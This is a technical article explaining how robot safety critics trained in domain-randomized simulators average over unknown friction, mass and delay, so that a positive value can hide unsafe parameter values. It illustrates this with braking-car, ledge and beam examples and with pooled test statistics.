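# Averaging over model uncertainty in safety critics trained with domain randomization

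## Safety critics and randomized simulators

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how close a robot is to a failure it can no longer avoid. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error over many runs, and then use its output on the robot to decide when a backup controller should take over. Most training happens in simulators because real crashes are expensive. A simulator's friction, masses and delays never quite match the real robot's, so engineers vary them at random from run to run. A critic that trains on this mixture without receiving the varied quantities as an input learns an average over their values, and that average can indicate safety even when the robot would crash under some plausible values.

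### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. Its *state* x is the information needed to predict what happens next, here its speed and its distance to the wall. The *action* u is what the controller picks at each instant, brake or throttle. The *failure set* contains the states to avoid, those in which the car has hit the wall. The *safety margin* g(x) is a signed distance to that set, positive while the car is outside it. In this example, g(x) is the gap between the car and the wall in metres.

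The margin alone doesn't show whether a crash can still be avoided. Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and full braking slows it by 8 m/s every second. It needs 25 m to stop, so the crash is already certain even though the margin is still 20 m. In the lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac (2022) distinguishes the failure set, which contains the unacceptable states, from the unsafe set, which contains the states from which no controller can prevent a later failure.

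The *safety value* V(x) captures the second idea. It is the smallest margin the car will have from state x onward if the controller does its best to stay safe. For a braking car, V = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance, v the speed and a the deceleration. At 40 m and 20 m/s, the value is 40 − 25 = +15, so the car can stop with 15 m to spare. At 20 m and the same speed, it is −5, with the overshoot counted as negative distance. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set in which some controller can keep the car indefinitely. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compute this set for a small car on a race track, where the set shrinks away from the edges as speed rises.

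Few systems have a formula like the braking car's. Wang and colleagues describe their track car with five variables and solve for V on a grid of roughly 159 million points. Each additional variable multiplies the number of points, and they put the practical limit at about six variables. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 123 numbers to describe a humanoid walking on flat ground. For systems too large for a grid, a neural network approximates V from sampled experience.

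### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Write f(x,u) for the state that follows x after action u. The safety value then satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u)) }

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the worst margin after the best next action. Reinforcement learning turns equations like this into an update rule, which starts with any guess for V and repeatedly substitutes it into the right-hand side to get the next guess.

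The procedure can get stuck on a wrong value with this equation. For a parked car that is 15 m from the wall and can only stay where it is, the equation reduces to V = min{15, V}. The correct value, 15, satisfies it, but so does any smaller number, such as 3 or −7, so a first guess below 15 never improves.

The remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1−γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u)) }

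The first term gives a small weight to the current margin, and the second gives the remaining weight to the old equation. Wang and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues, so with probability 1−γ it ends here and only the current margin counts. For the parked car, 15 is now the only solution. With γ = 0.9, a first guess of −7 becomes −4.8, then −2.82, and the error shrinks by 10% at each iteration.

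Such an update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. It therefore has exactly one solution, and repeating it converges to that solution from any starting guess. The minimum and maximum alone guarantee only that the guesses do not move further apart. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) states the contraction property as a theorem, with γ as the factor.

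Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) introduced the equation to reinforcement learning in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, using the discount from their own earlier work. They checked learned values against analytic and numerical solutions and applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists the 2019 method among those that assume deterministic dynamics. The equation contains one function f and no term for a friction coefficient that might differ between the simulator and the floor.

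Discounting can bias the value upward because it mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the worst future one. A car that can no longer avoid the wall may therefore score above zero while it is still far away. The bias vanishes as γ approaches 1, which is why engineers usually raise γ during training. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the discount as ad hoc.

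Slow learning can cause more error in a safety critic than the discount itself. Chen and colleagues used the discounted equation to train a critic for a simulated humanoid, scoring a fixed walking policy instead of the best possible action. After 2,000 training steps, the critic labelled 49% of the states that led to a loss of balance as safe. They attribute this to each update passing information about a fall back by only one time step. A variant that kept the one-step update but dropped the explicit discount did about as badly, at 47%, while looking many steps ahead reduced the figure to 0.2%. The physics was the same in training and evaluation, with no randomized parameters, so a critic can be badly wrong even without averaging over model uncertainty.

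### How a filter uses the sign

A *safety filter* is a run-time rule between the task controller and the motors. In Wang and colleagues' version, the task controller proposes an action and the filter evaluates V at the state that would follow. The filter lets the action through if the value is zero or more, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest safety value. Many critics take the action as a second input, written Q(x,u), so the filter needs no model of the robot to look one step ahead.

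The filter does nothing when the car is at 40 m, whatever the driver wants. It brakes fully once the remaining distance equals the stopping distance. If V is exact, a car that starts safe stays safe, and the filter interferes as little as possible.

Because the filter intervenes so late, the critic has to get the sign right. If it outputs +1 when the true value is −1, the car rolls past the last point at which braking would have worked, whereas a larger error that keeps the sign, such as +10 for a true value of +15, does no harm. Engineers can set the threshold somewhat above zero to add a safety margin, and some filters adjust the action gradually instead of switching, which avoids jerky motion near the boundary. Both methods still rely on the critic being roughly right about where the boundary lies.

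### Randomizing the simulator

The braking example assumes that the car loses 8 m/s of speed each second, as it would on a dry road. On a wet road it might lose only 4 m/s each second, in which case the stopping distance is 50 m and the safety value at 40 m drops from +15 to −10. Quantities of this kind, such as friction, mass, motor strength and delay, are called the *simulator parameters* θ. Each has one true value for a given robot in a given place, but the designer does not know it exactly. The *plausible set* Θ contains all the values of θ that the designer considers possible.

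*Domain randomization* means training in simulation with θ drawn from a chosen distribution over Θ, usually at the start of each episode, and held fixed until the episode ends. The hope is that a controller that works across the whole range will also work on the real robot, as if the robot were another draw from the distribution.

Domain randomization became popular through work on vision. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin et al., 2017) varied textures, lighting and camera positions in synthetic images until a detector trained only on these images could locate real objects. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng et al., 2018) varied the simulated masses, friction and damping for a robot arm that pushed a puck across a table.

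*Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a simulator that runs thousands of copies of a scene in parallel on graphics processors and includes domain randomization as a standard feature. Chen and colleagues used Isaac Lab to train the walking policies for their real humanoid. They drew friction between 0.3 and 1.0, changed the torso mass by −1 to +3 kg, and gave the robot a random push every five seconds.

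Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), for example, train a safety critic on such a mixture in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, using a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. They randomize masses, inertias, joint and motor properties and contact parameters. They also add sensor noise, control delays, dropped joint signals, pushes and varied starting poses.

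The critic in the main experiments receives the state and the action, but not θ. It is trained on recorded moments, each labelled 1 if the robot stays up for the next H steps and 0 if it does not, and it learns to predict the probability of a 1 without using the Bellman equation. Of the horizons compared, H = 25 (half a second) worked best.

Ju and colleagues chose a critic that takes the action as an input, partly because of the randomization. They also tried a critic that looked one step ahead with a nominal simulator model, but on rough ground with strong pushes it sometimes predicted danger where there was little. The critic that takes the action as an input avoids that mismatch because it learns from what happened under the randomized physics, though they acknowledge that it "can inherit uncertainty induced by randomization".

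They try to cover this with five separately initialized networks, giving most weight to the pessimistic estimates. This may not be enough, because all five networks learn from the same mixed data and, with plenty of it, may converge on the same mixture.

Under pushes, the critic misclassified 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground, which it had not trained on. An earlier type of fall predictor did worse, at 17% and 25%. The reported accuracy of about 0.6 for both methods is hard to reconcile with such low error rates, so the comparison is more useful than the absolute numbers. The tests vary pushes, motor noise and terrain, and the results pool all episodes, so they cannot show whether the failures cluster at particular masses or friction values.

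### Noise and fixed unknowns

Ju and colleagues randomize quantities with two kinds of uncertainty. Sensor noise changes from moment to moment, while the robot's mass is the same at every step of every run but is not known exactly.

The braking car shows how much depends on whether the road surface is redrawn at every step or drawn once per run. Suppose the car starts 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and in both cases its deceleration at any single step is equally likely to be 8 or 4 m/s². If the surface is redrawn at random fifty times a second, the deceleration averages about 6 m/s², and practically every car stops after about 33 m, short of the wall. If the surface is drawn once for the whole run, half the cars stop after 25 m, while the other half need 50 m and crash.

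The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different guarantees. Wang and colleagues distinguish stochastic certificates, which guarantee safety with some probability, from robust ones, which must hold for every disturbance in a bounded set. A probabilistic guarantee suits noise that constantly changes, but it can mislead when the unknown is fixed. If a controller is safe for 99% of the values in Θ, a robot whose friction falls in the other 1% may crash on every run, because its friction stays the same from one run to the next.

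"Safe for every plausible model" is the robust statement, applied to θ. Let π be the controller, which may use everything it has observed so far, and let x₀ be the starting state. Then π is safe for every plausible model from x₀ if

g(x_t) ≥ 0 for every θ in Θ and every time t ≥ 0,

where the states x_t are those that follow when π controls the robot with parameters θ. Fisac gives the general form in the lecture slides: for every way the environment may behave within a declared set, and for every permitted start, the system never enters the failure set. The promise covers only what the designer declared. If the true θ lies outside Θ, it is void.

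The definition requires one controller that works for all θ, which is stricter than requiring each θ to have a controller that works. Suppose the car can no longer stop and has to swerve around an obstacle, with ice on either the left or the right side of the road. Each of these two models has a safe controller, which swerves away from the ice. But no single controller is safe for both unless the car can find out where the ice is before it has to turn.

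## How the average enters the critic's training

A safety critic implicitly averages over friction and mass because the training program leaves θ out of the data it stores and then fits the critic by minimizing a squared error.

### One update

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws θ, say a friction of 0.5 and 2 kg of extra mass, and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. At each step, the controller picks an action u in state x, and the simulator computes the next state x' = f(x,u,θ). Wang and colleagues describe such a simulator as a black box that returns the next state for a given state and input. The training program then saves the triple (x,u,x'), which doesn't include θ.

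Later the program picks a batch of saved triples and computes a target for each:

y = (1−γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), V(x') }, with V(x') = max over u' of Q(x',u')

This is the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, with the recorded next state in place of the function f. The program adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (Q(x,u) − y)².

If f were a single fixed function, all records with the same x and u would have the same next state and so the same target. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. Their dynamics depend only on state and control, and they show that reinforcement learning then approximates a reachability equation from samples. In a randomized simulator, the same x and u lead to different next states under different θ, so the network gets conflicting targets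 for one input but can output only one number.

### Why the output is a mean

Let m be the mean of the targets for a given x and u. For any output q,

E[(q − y)²] = (q − m)² + Var(y)

The variance doesn't depend on q, so the error is smallest at q = m. Suppose half the records have a target of +4 and the other half −2. An output of 1 gives a mean squared error of 9. An output of −2, which is correct for the worse half, gives 18, so training moves the network away from −2.

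Since g(x) is the same in every record with that x, only V(x') varies, and the critic approaches

Q(x,u) = (1−γ) g(x) + γ E[ min{ g(x), V(f(x,u,θ)) } ]

where E is the mean over the values of θ behind the records with that x and u. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen and colleagues write the same kind of update as a small move from the old value towards each sampled target. High targets pull the value up, low ones pull it down, and the pulls balance at the mean. A real network also blends neighbouring states, so it reaches the mean only approximately, but more data and a larger network bring it closer to the mean and no closer to the worst case.

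The problem can't be detected from the training run. As long as the mix of θ in the data stays constant, the averaged equation is still a contraction with factor γ, because a mean never changes by more than the largest change among its terms. The critic therefore converges. The remaining error is the variance, and ordinary sensor noise would leave the same kind of error.

The task controller is explicitly trained to do well on average. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) defines the goal of domain randomization as maximizing expected return over a distribution of parameters. A delivery robot that is a little slow on some floors may be acceptable if its average speed is good. A safety critic trained on the same data averages in the same way, but its users read the sign of its output as a judgment about whether one particular robot is safe.

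*Agile But Safe* (2024) describes a typical critic of this kind, for a four-legged robot that runs among obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s. The training of its running policy randomizes friction between 0.4 and 1.1 and varies body mass by up to 1.5 kg either way. The critic then learns from 200,000 simulated episodes of that policy by minimizing squared error against a one-step target, with γ = 0.999999. Its inputs are the robot's velocities, the goal position and 11 distances to obstacles. If those episodes keep the randomization, the critic averages over friction and mass. It also averages over the joint angles, which the designers left out of the inputs to prevent overfitting. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (2025) keeps the squared error but adds estimated physical parameters to the critic's inputs.

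### Before or after the minimum

The formula above takes the minimum for each θ separately, then averages the results. Some papers take the mean first. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses min{ g(x), E[V(x')] } for systems with random transitions.

The order in which the minimum and the mean are taken can change the result. Suppose the present margin g(x) is 1 and V(x') is +3 or −1 with equal probability. Taking the minimum first gives 1 and −1, which average to 0. Taking the mean first gives 1, and the minimum of that and g(x) is also 1. Taking the mean first never gives a lower result than taking the minimum first, because outcomes above the present margin can then offset bad ones. The two orders agree when all possible values of V(x') lie on the same side of g(x).

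When a critic learns from single stored transitions, the program takes the minimum for each transition before the squared error averages over them, regardless of the order in the paper's equation. The convergence proof by Rao and colleagues assumes that the sampled targets are unbiased estimates of the equation with the mean inside the minimum. A target computed from one stored next state is biased when the next state is random and the minimum cuts off some outcomes. The program would have to average V over many next states from the same x and u before taking the minimum.

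One-step learning takes the minimum before the mean only for the next step, though. For everything later, it takes the mean first, because V(x') is itself a learned mean over what happens after x'. Suppose the present margin is 1, and from x' onward the worst margin will be +5 or −3 with equal probability. The critic stores V(x') = 1 and computes min{1, 1} = 1. But the smallest margins over the complete runs are 1 and −3, and their mean is −1.

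### Redrawn at every step or fixed for the episode

*Bootstrapping* means estimating the future from V(x') instead of observing it. The estimate V(x') comes from all the records that start at x', so it does not depend on which θ led there. When unrolled over two steps, the equation averages over θ separately at each step. It therefore describes a robot whose friction and mass change at random at every step, even though the simulator kept them fixed within each episode.

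Alternatively, each episode can be followed to its end, with the smallest margin along the way as the target. The whole target then depends on a single θ, and minimizing the squared error trains the critic to predict the mean of that smallest margin over θ. Ju and colleagues do something similar over the next H steps, so their predicted probability averages over values of θ that stay fixed during those steps.

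*λ-Reachability* lies between the two. Its targets cover a random number of steps, averaging 1/(1−λ) before a cap is applied, and may use the old estimate for the steps after that. The average is one step at λ = 0 and about 100 steps at λ = 0.99, and θ stays fixed during those steps.

Two small cases show that neither kind of average is always more cautious. In both, the margin is −1 after a failure and +1 otherwise, and γ is practically 1, so the value is 1 minus twice the probability of failure. Assume for now that the data contain the same mix of θ at every state.

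In one example, a robot is sliding towards a ledge ten steps away. On slippery ground it moves one step closer each time, and on ground with good grip it stops permanently. Half the values of θ make the ground slippery. If θ stays fixed, half the robots fall and the value is 0. If θ is redrawn at each step, a fall requires ten slippery draws in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The value is then +0.998, so one-step learning treats the state as almost certainly safe even though half the plausible robots would fall.

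In the other case, a robot stands on a narrow beam for fifty steps, and a single slippery step makes it fall. One in ten values of θ is slippery. With θ fixed, 10% of the robots fall and the value is +0.8. With θ redrawn at each step, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, get through all fifty steps, and the value is −0.99.

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of target on a real humanoid whose walking policy had been trained with random friction and mass. On flat ground, a critic trained on discounted one-step targets classified 45% of the states that led to a failure as safe, compared with 20% for one trained on full-trajectory labels. When people threw balls at the robot, the rates were 72% and 23%. Redrawing θ may contribute to this difference, but the experiment can't isolate its effect. A similar gap appeared in their simulations without randomized parameters, where the slow spread of information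 about falls was enough to cause it.

### How the averages compare with the worst case

Write J(π,θ) for the smallest margin that the robot meets under policy π and parameters θ. The policy may use everything observed so far, but nobody tells it θ. Four values of the same starting state are worth distinguishing:

- V_adv = max over π of the smallest margin when an adversary picks a new θ at every step
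- V_fix = max over π of min over θ of J(π,θ)
- V_avg = max over π of E[J(π,θ)], with one θ per episode
- V_know = min over θ of max over π of J(π,θ)

"Safe for every plausible model" means V_fix ≥ 0. V_know is the worst result among controllers that each know their own θ.

These values satisfy V_adv ≤ V_fix ≤ V_avg and V_fix ≤ V_know. The adversary can choose the same θ every time, so it does at least as much harm as the worst fixed θ. A mean is never below the minimum, so V_avg is at least V_fix. A controller that knows θ can use a different policy for each value, so it does at least as well as any single policy. Either V_avg or V_know can be larger.

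Let V_red be the value when the simulator redraws θ at random at every step. It is at least V_adv, because random draws do no more harm than an adversary's choices. Beyond that it has no fixed place, as four cases show:

| Case | V_adv | V_fix | V_avg | V_know | V_red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge: ten slippery steps in a row cause a fall | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +0.998 |
| Beam: one slippery step causes a fall | −1 | −1 | +0.8 | −1 | −0.99 |
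| Changing grip: a fall only if the grip changes between steps | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | about −1 |
| Hidden ice on the left or right, one swerve | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

In the changing-grip case, the robot can handle slippery ground and firm ground but not a switch from one to the other. No fixed θ harms it, but a switch is practically certain over fifty random draws. V_red is therefore lower than the other three values in this case, but it is higher than all of them at the ledge. Neither a positive nor a negative V_red determines the sign of V_fix. Adversarial training, which aims at V_adv, can err only on the side of caution if it finds the true minimum.

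The hidden-ice case is the swerve described earlier. It is the only one of the four in which V_fix and V_know differ.

### The data set the weights

Engineers choose the distribution from which the simulator draws θ, but the critic's average doesn't use the same weights. The critic learns from stored transitions, and episodes with some values of θ contribute more transitions than others. If p(θ) is the chosen probability and n(θ) is the average number of transitions that an episode with θ contributes at a given x and u, the weight of θ there is proportional to p(θ) × n(θ).

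Episodes that crash end early, so they contribute few records. On the beam, a slippery episode leaves one record before the fall, while a firm one leaves fifty. If the standing robot looks the same at every step, slippery ground accounts for 0.1 × 1 records against 0.9 × 50 for firm ground, so its weight in the average drops from 10% to 0.2%.

The error depends on the critic's training target. For a robot just placed on the beam, a critic trained on full-episode outcomes predicts a 0.2% probability of falling, when the true figure is 10%. A critic trained on one-step targets applies the 0.2% to every step, which adds up to 10.5% over fifty steps. That total is nearly right, but it spreads the risk over the whole run when all of the risk is in the first step.

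In the ledge example, episodes on slippery ground contribute more records. If every episode starts ten steps from the edge, only robots on slippery ground ever get closer, so any closer position reveals θ. The one-step critic then finds the correct value of 0. If episodes start equally often at each of the ten distances, both kinds of ground occur at every distance, but slippery ground is more common near the edge. The critic's probability of sliding one step further is 1/2 at ten steps, 2/3 at nine and so on up to 10/11 at the last step. Multiplying these gives a 1/11 probability of sliding all the way from ten steps over the edge. The true probability is 1/2, and an even mix of ground at every step would give 1/1,024. How far one-step learning departs from the fixed-θ average depends on where episodes start and how much the state reveals about θ.

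The weights also shift during training. Ju and colleagues note that unsafe events become rarer as the policy improves, so the critic may forget failures it saw earlier. They store safe and unsafe records separately and draw a fixed proportion of each batch from each store. This keeps failures in every batch, but it changes what the critic's output means. Suppose 1% of all records are unsafe, but 10% of the records at a certain state are. If half of each batch comes from the unsafe store, 92% of the training examples at that state will be unsafe. The critic's risk estimate there becomes much higher and is no longer the probability of a fall under the chosen distribution.

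The two stores balance outcomes but don't balance values of θ. A mass that causes one fall in a thousand remains rare among the unsafe records if other masses cause most of the falls. Ju and colleagues also give less weight to unsafe records whose failure is further away, because they consider those labels less certain. This weighting shifts the average back towards safety for failures that build up slowly.

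*Agile But Safe* divides each episode's error by the number of steps, so when a collision cuts an episode short, each of its records counts for more. On the beam, this would restore the 10% weight exactly, because all the records belong to the same state. In general, it gives each episode the same total weight but does not equalize the weights at each state, because runs with different θ pass through different states.

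### Twin critics and memory

Many reinforcement learning programs train two critics and use the smaller estimate to compute targets. Both critics estimate the same mean over θ, so taking the minimum does not give the value for the worst θ. In the example with targets of +4 and −2, the critics might output 0.9 and 1.1. The minimum is 0.9, while the value for the worse θ is −2. More data brings the two estimates closer together but does not close the gap to −2.

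Chen and colleagues train two critics towards one shared target in this way. Positive values mean danger in their sign convention, the opposite of the one used here, so the smaller estimate indicates less danger. They use it to keep spurious danger signals from spreading through the targets. On the robot, they take the mean of the two critics. Using the smaller estimate corrects estimation error but adds no caution about θ.

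The same objection applies to larger ensembles, such as the one Ju and colleagues use to try to capture uncertainty about the randomized parameters. If a state is safe for 70% of the values of θ in the data, each well-trained network will output about 0.7, so disagreement between the networks doesn't measure uncertainty about θ.

Giving the critic memory is a better solution. A critic that receives the recent history h of states and actions instead of x alone learns E[y | h, u], so it averages over the values of θ in the episodes that produced the same history, weighted by how often each occurs. If a heavy robot accelerates more slowly, a few steps may be enough to rule out most masses. On average, adding an input cannot increase the spread of the targets. A complete history also removes the redrawing of θ, because each later estimate uses all the earlier evidence about θ along with any new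 evidence.

A critic that receives history still outputs a mean, but over fewer values of θ. Suppose the value is +4 on firm ground and −2 on slippery ground, with equal weights and a mean of +1. If the history then makes firm ground four times as likely as slippery ground, the mean rises to +2.8. The critic now rates the situation as safer, although slippery ground is still plausible and just as dangerous. History also can't help before the robot has done anything that reveals θ, as with the hidden ice. The humanoid policies of Chen and colleagues receive the last five observations, which cover about a tenth of a second.

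An *asymmetric critic* receives information during training that the controller won't have on the robot. Whether it still averages over θ depends on that information. When Chen and colleagues trained the walking policy for their real robot, the critic that scored task performance received the body's linear velocity as an extra input, but not friction or mass, so its estimates remained averages over both.

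A more general approach is to treat the unknown θ as a hidden part of the state. The task is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the controller observes only part of the state. In an *epistemic POMDP*, the hidden part is which of several possible environments is the real one. The usual objective is to maximize expected return under the controller's current beliefs, so here too the beliefs become more precise, but the objective is still an average over them.

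### When randomized training transfers

The best theoretical case for averaging concerns policies. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) study how much reward a policy loses in the real world when it is trained only in a randomized simulator. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average total reward over M equally likely models, with the model fixed for each episode. The *gap* is the best possible total reward in the real model minus the total this policy obtains there.

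If the real model is one of the M models, the gap grows only as about the square root of the number of steps H, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero in long runs. If every pair of models differs clearly in at least one state and action, the gap grows even more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of H. In both cases, the policy needs memory to find out which model it is in and act accordingly. A policy without memory can keep losing reward at every step.

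The proof also requires that, in every model, some policy can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. Chen, Hu and colleagues give the example of a mechanical arm, which can always return to an earlier position. Safety problems usually violate this condition because some failures, such as a robot driving off a ledge, can't be undone.

They show that without the condition, the gap can be proportional to H, which is as bad as it can be. In their example, the controller starts by choosing one of M actions. In each model, a different action earns reward forever, and every other action leads to a state with no reward and no exit. The controller cannot tell which model it is in before it chooses, so with probability 1 − 1/M it chooses wrong and gets no reward. The hidden ice example has the same structure with two actions.

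Averaging can also produce a policy that does not adapt to a rare model it could have identified. In another of their constructions, one action always gives a reward of 1/2 per step. A second action gives less than 1/4 in all but one of the 4H + 5 models, and 1 in the exceptional model. Trying the second action once loses more than 1/4 in each of the 4H + 4 ordinary models, or more than H + 1 in total, and gains at most H/2 in the exceptional one. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it, and loses H/2 when the exceptional model is the real one.

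A bound on the average gap also bounds the gap for a single model, because no policy can beat the best policy for a given model, so gaps are never negative. If the average gap is ε, a model with probability p contributes p times its own gap to that average, so its gap is at most ε/p. With M equally likely models, Chen, Hu and colleagues obtain a bound of M times the average. For infinitely many models, they divide by the probability of drawing a model close to the real one.

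The guarantee limits the gap in any one model to the average gap divided by that model's probability p, so it is weak for rare models. An average gap of 2 cm allows a gap of up to 2 m in a model with a probability of 1%, and up to 20 m at 0.1%. If the models of concern become rarer, the guarantee for them improves only if the average gap shrinks faster than their probability.

Even this bound does not apply to a safety critic, because it requires quantities that are never negative. Safety values can be positive or negative, so large positive values under easy parameters can cancel a negative value under hard ones. A positive mean by itself therefore does not limit how negative the value for a single θ may be.

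## How an average hides unsafe parameter values

The share of unsafe parameter values that a positive average can hide depends on how large the safe and unsafe margins are.

### A car that may be on ice

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 40 m from an obstacle it can avoid only by braking. The road is either dry (probability 0.9), with a friction coefficient μ of 0.9 between tyres and road, or icy (probability 0.1), with μ = 0.2. The coefficient stays the same for the whole approach.

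Full braking slows the car by 9.81μ m/s every second, so it stops after v²/(2 × 9.81μ) metres, which is 22.7 m on the dry road and 101.9 m on ice. The safety value at 40 m is therefore +17.3 m on the dry road and −61.9 m on ice, again counting overshoot as negative distance.

A critic that learns from whole episodes without seeing μ approaches the mean of these values:

0.9 × 17.3 − 0.1 × 61.9 = +9.4 m

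The 9.4 m margin is an average that no car in the training data actually has. Nine in ten cars can stop with 17.3 m to spare, and the tenth hits the obstacle at 15.6 m/s (56 km/h) even if it brakes immediately. The safety filter receives the positive average in both cases, so it doesn't intervene.

### How much unsafe probability a positive average allows

Let p be the probability of an unsafe parameter value, m⁺ the mean margin over the safe values, and m⁻ the mean size of the negative margin over the unsafe ones. The average is (1−p)m⁺ − p m⁻, which is positive when

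p < m⁺ / (m⁺ + m⁻)

For the car at 40 m, this limit is 17.3/79.3, or 22%. Even if ice were twice as common, the critic would still output a positive margin.

The average margin also can't be converted into a failure probability. Whether cars start braking at 40 m or 25 m, 10% of them crash, but the average margin is +9.4 m at 40 m and −5.6 m at 25 m. The sign changes because the dry-road margin shrinks, while the probability of ice stays the same.

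The figure of −61.9 m applies only if the critic's training data include the full overshoot. A simulator usually ends the episode at the collision, and designers often clip the margin so that a few extreme values don't dominate training. If the lowest possible value is −5 m, the limit on p becomes 17.3/22.3, or 78%. If the episode ends on contact, so that the recorded margin never falls below −0.1 m, the limit is 99%.

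Clipping leaves the sign of each individual value unchanged, so it would not harm a critic that received μ as an input. This critic averages the clipped values, so clipping can change the sign of its output. Clipping only the safe side makes the critic more conservative. With safe margins capped at +5 m and the full −61.9 m on ice, the average turns negative once p exceeds 7.5%, compared with 50% when both sides are capped at 5 m.

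Several published critics use bounded margins. In the sign convention used here, *Agile But Safe* scores an undesired collision −1 and everything else +1, with a gradual transition over the last ten steps before a collision. If the value were only an average of these scores, it would stay positive until half the runs ended in a collision. The actual value also depends on how close the robot gets to its goal, and the filter requires at least 0.05 instead of zero, so the filter would tolerate collisions in somewhat fewer than half the runs.

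Chen and colleagues use a similar scale for a humanoid that has to avoid thrown balls. A hit scores −1, and the distance term falls from +1 at twice a set minimum distance to 0 at that minimum. If each miss scores +0.5 because the ball gets no closer than 1.5 times the minimum distance, the average stays positive until a third of the balls hit. With the same scores, an average over friction and mass values would stay positive until a third of those values were unsafe.

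### When the filter brakes

A filter that brakes when the averaged value reaches zero starts braking at 30.6 m, the average of the two stopping distances. On ice, the car needs 101.9 m to stop, but at that distance the averaged value is still +71.4 m, so the filter does not brake.

One-step learning can make the car brake even later because it treats friction as if the simulator redrew it at every step. The average friction is 0.83, so the car appears to need only about 24.6 m to stop. This figure assumes many steps per second and the same mix of dry and icy records at every state.

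| Basis of the safety value | Braking starts at | Impact speed on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Episode average | 30.6 m | 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) |
| Friction redrawn at each step | about 24.6 m | 17.4 m/s (63 km/h) |
| Episode average with values clipped at −5 m | 23.2 m | 17.6 m/s (63 km/h) |
| Lowest plausible friction | 101.9 m | none, the car stops |

With clipping, the filter brakes only about half a metre earlier than it would if ice did not exist. With each of the three averages, the impact speed is still at least 60 km/h, down from an original 72 km/h.

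Raising the filter's threshold above zero helps only if someone already knows how bad the hard cases are. To brake in time on ice at 20 m/s, the filter would need a threshold of +71.4 m on the episode average. At 10 m/s, all stopping distances are a quarter as long, so the right threshold is +17.8 m. A fixed threshold that suits one speed is too low at higher speeds and needlessly high at lower ones.

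### Wider ranges and small corners

With an averaged critic, widening the randomization range at the easy end makes a policy less robust, even though engineers often widen the range to make policies more robust.

Suppose friction is uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 1.0 instead of taking two values. A car travelling at 20 m/s with 40 m to stop can do so if friction is above about 0.51, so 39% of the range is unsafe. The mean stopping distance is 41.0 m and the averaged value is −1.0 m, so the filter brakes. If the engineers raise the upper limit of the range to 1.1, the mean stopping distance falls to 38.6 m and the averaged value rises to +1.4 m. The filter now lets the car continue, although the stopping distances for friction below 0.51 have not changed.

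If added cases with mean margin m make up a share q of the new training mixture, the new average margin is (1−q) times the old average plus q times m. Adding enough easy cases, for which m is positive, will therefore make any negative average positive.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may choose actions that are safe across the whole range, and so behave too cautiously on the nominal robot. A wider range can thus make a policy more cautious while making the critic that supervises it more optimistic.

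When several parameters are uncertain, the unsafe combinations can occupy a very small part of the range. Suppose a delivery robot tips over only when friction is in the lowest tenth of its range, the payload in the heaviest tenth and the control delay in the longest tenth. If the simulator draws the three independently, this combination has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the margin is +1 m everywhere else, the average stays positive unless the margin for this combination is −999 m or lower.

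Drawing each parameter independently may also understate how often such a corner occurs in reality. If a heavy payload drains the battery and a weak battery slows the motors, the bad values tend to occur together. In the extreme case where the worst tenths of all three parameters always coincide, their joint probability is 10%, compared with 0.1% under independent draws. The same textbook recommends randomizing with plausible ranges and dependencies between parameters, and testing at parameter settings not used in training.

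### What pooled test results miss

Random testing of the finished system has a similar weakness, because the success rate is also an average over all draws. If an unsafe region of parameter values has a probability of 0.1%, there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 independent draws will all miss it. The system could therefore pass all 1,000 tests even if every robot in that region crashes.

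More safe draws give a tighter upper bound on the failure probability. If that probability were 0.1% or more, a run of 2,995 safe draws would occur at most 5% of the time. About 3,000 draws without a failure therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.1%. For n safe draws, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the exact version of this bound, which gives 1.5% for 200 simulated trajectories without an event. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

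One failure among 3,000 draws raises the bound to about 0.16%. The draws also have to be independent. A thousand runs that repeat each of ten friction values a hundred times test only ten values.

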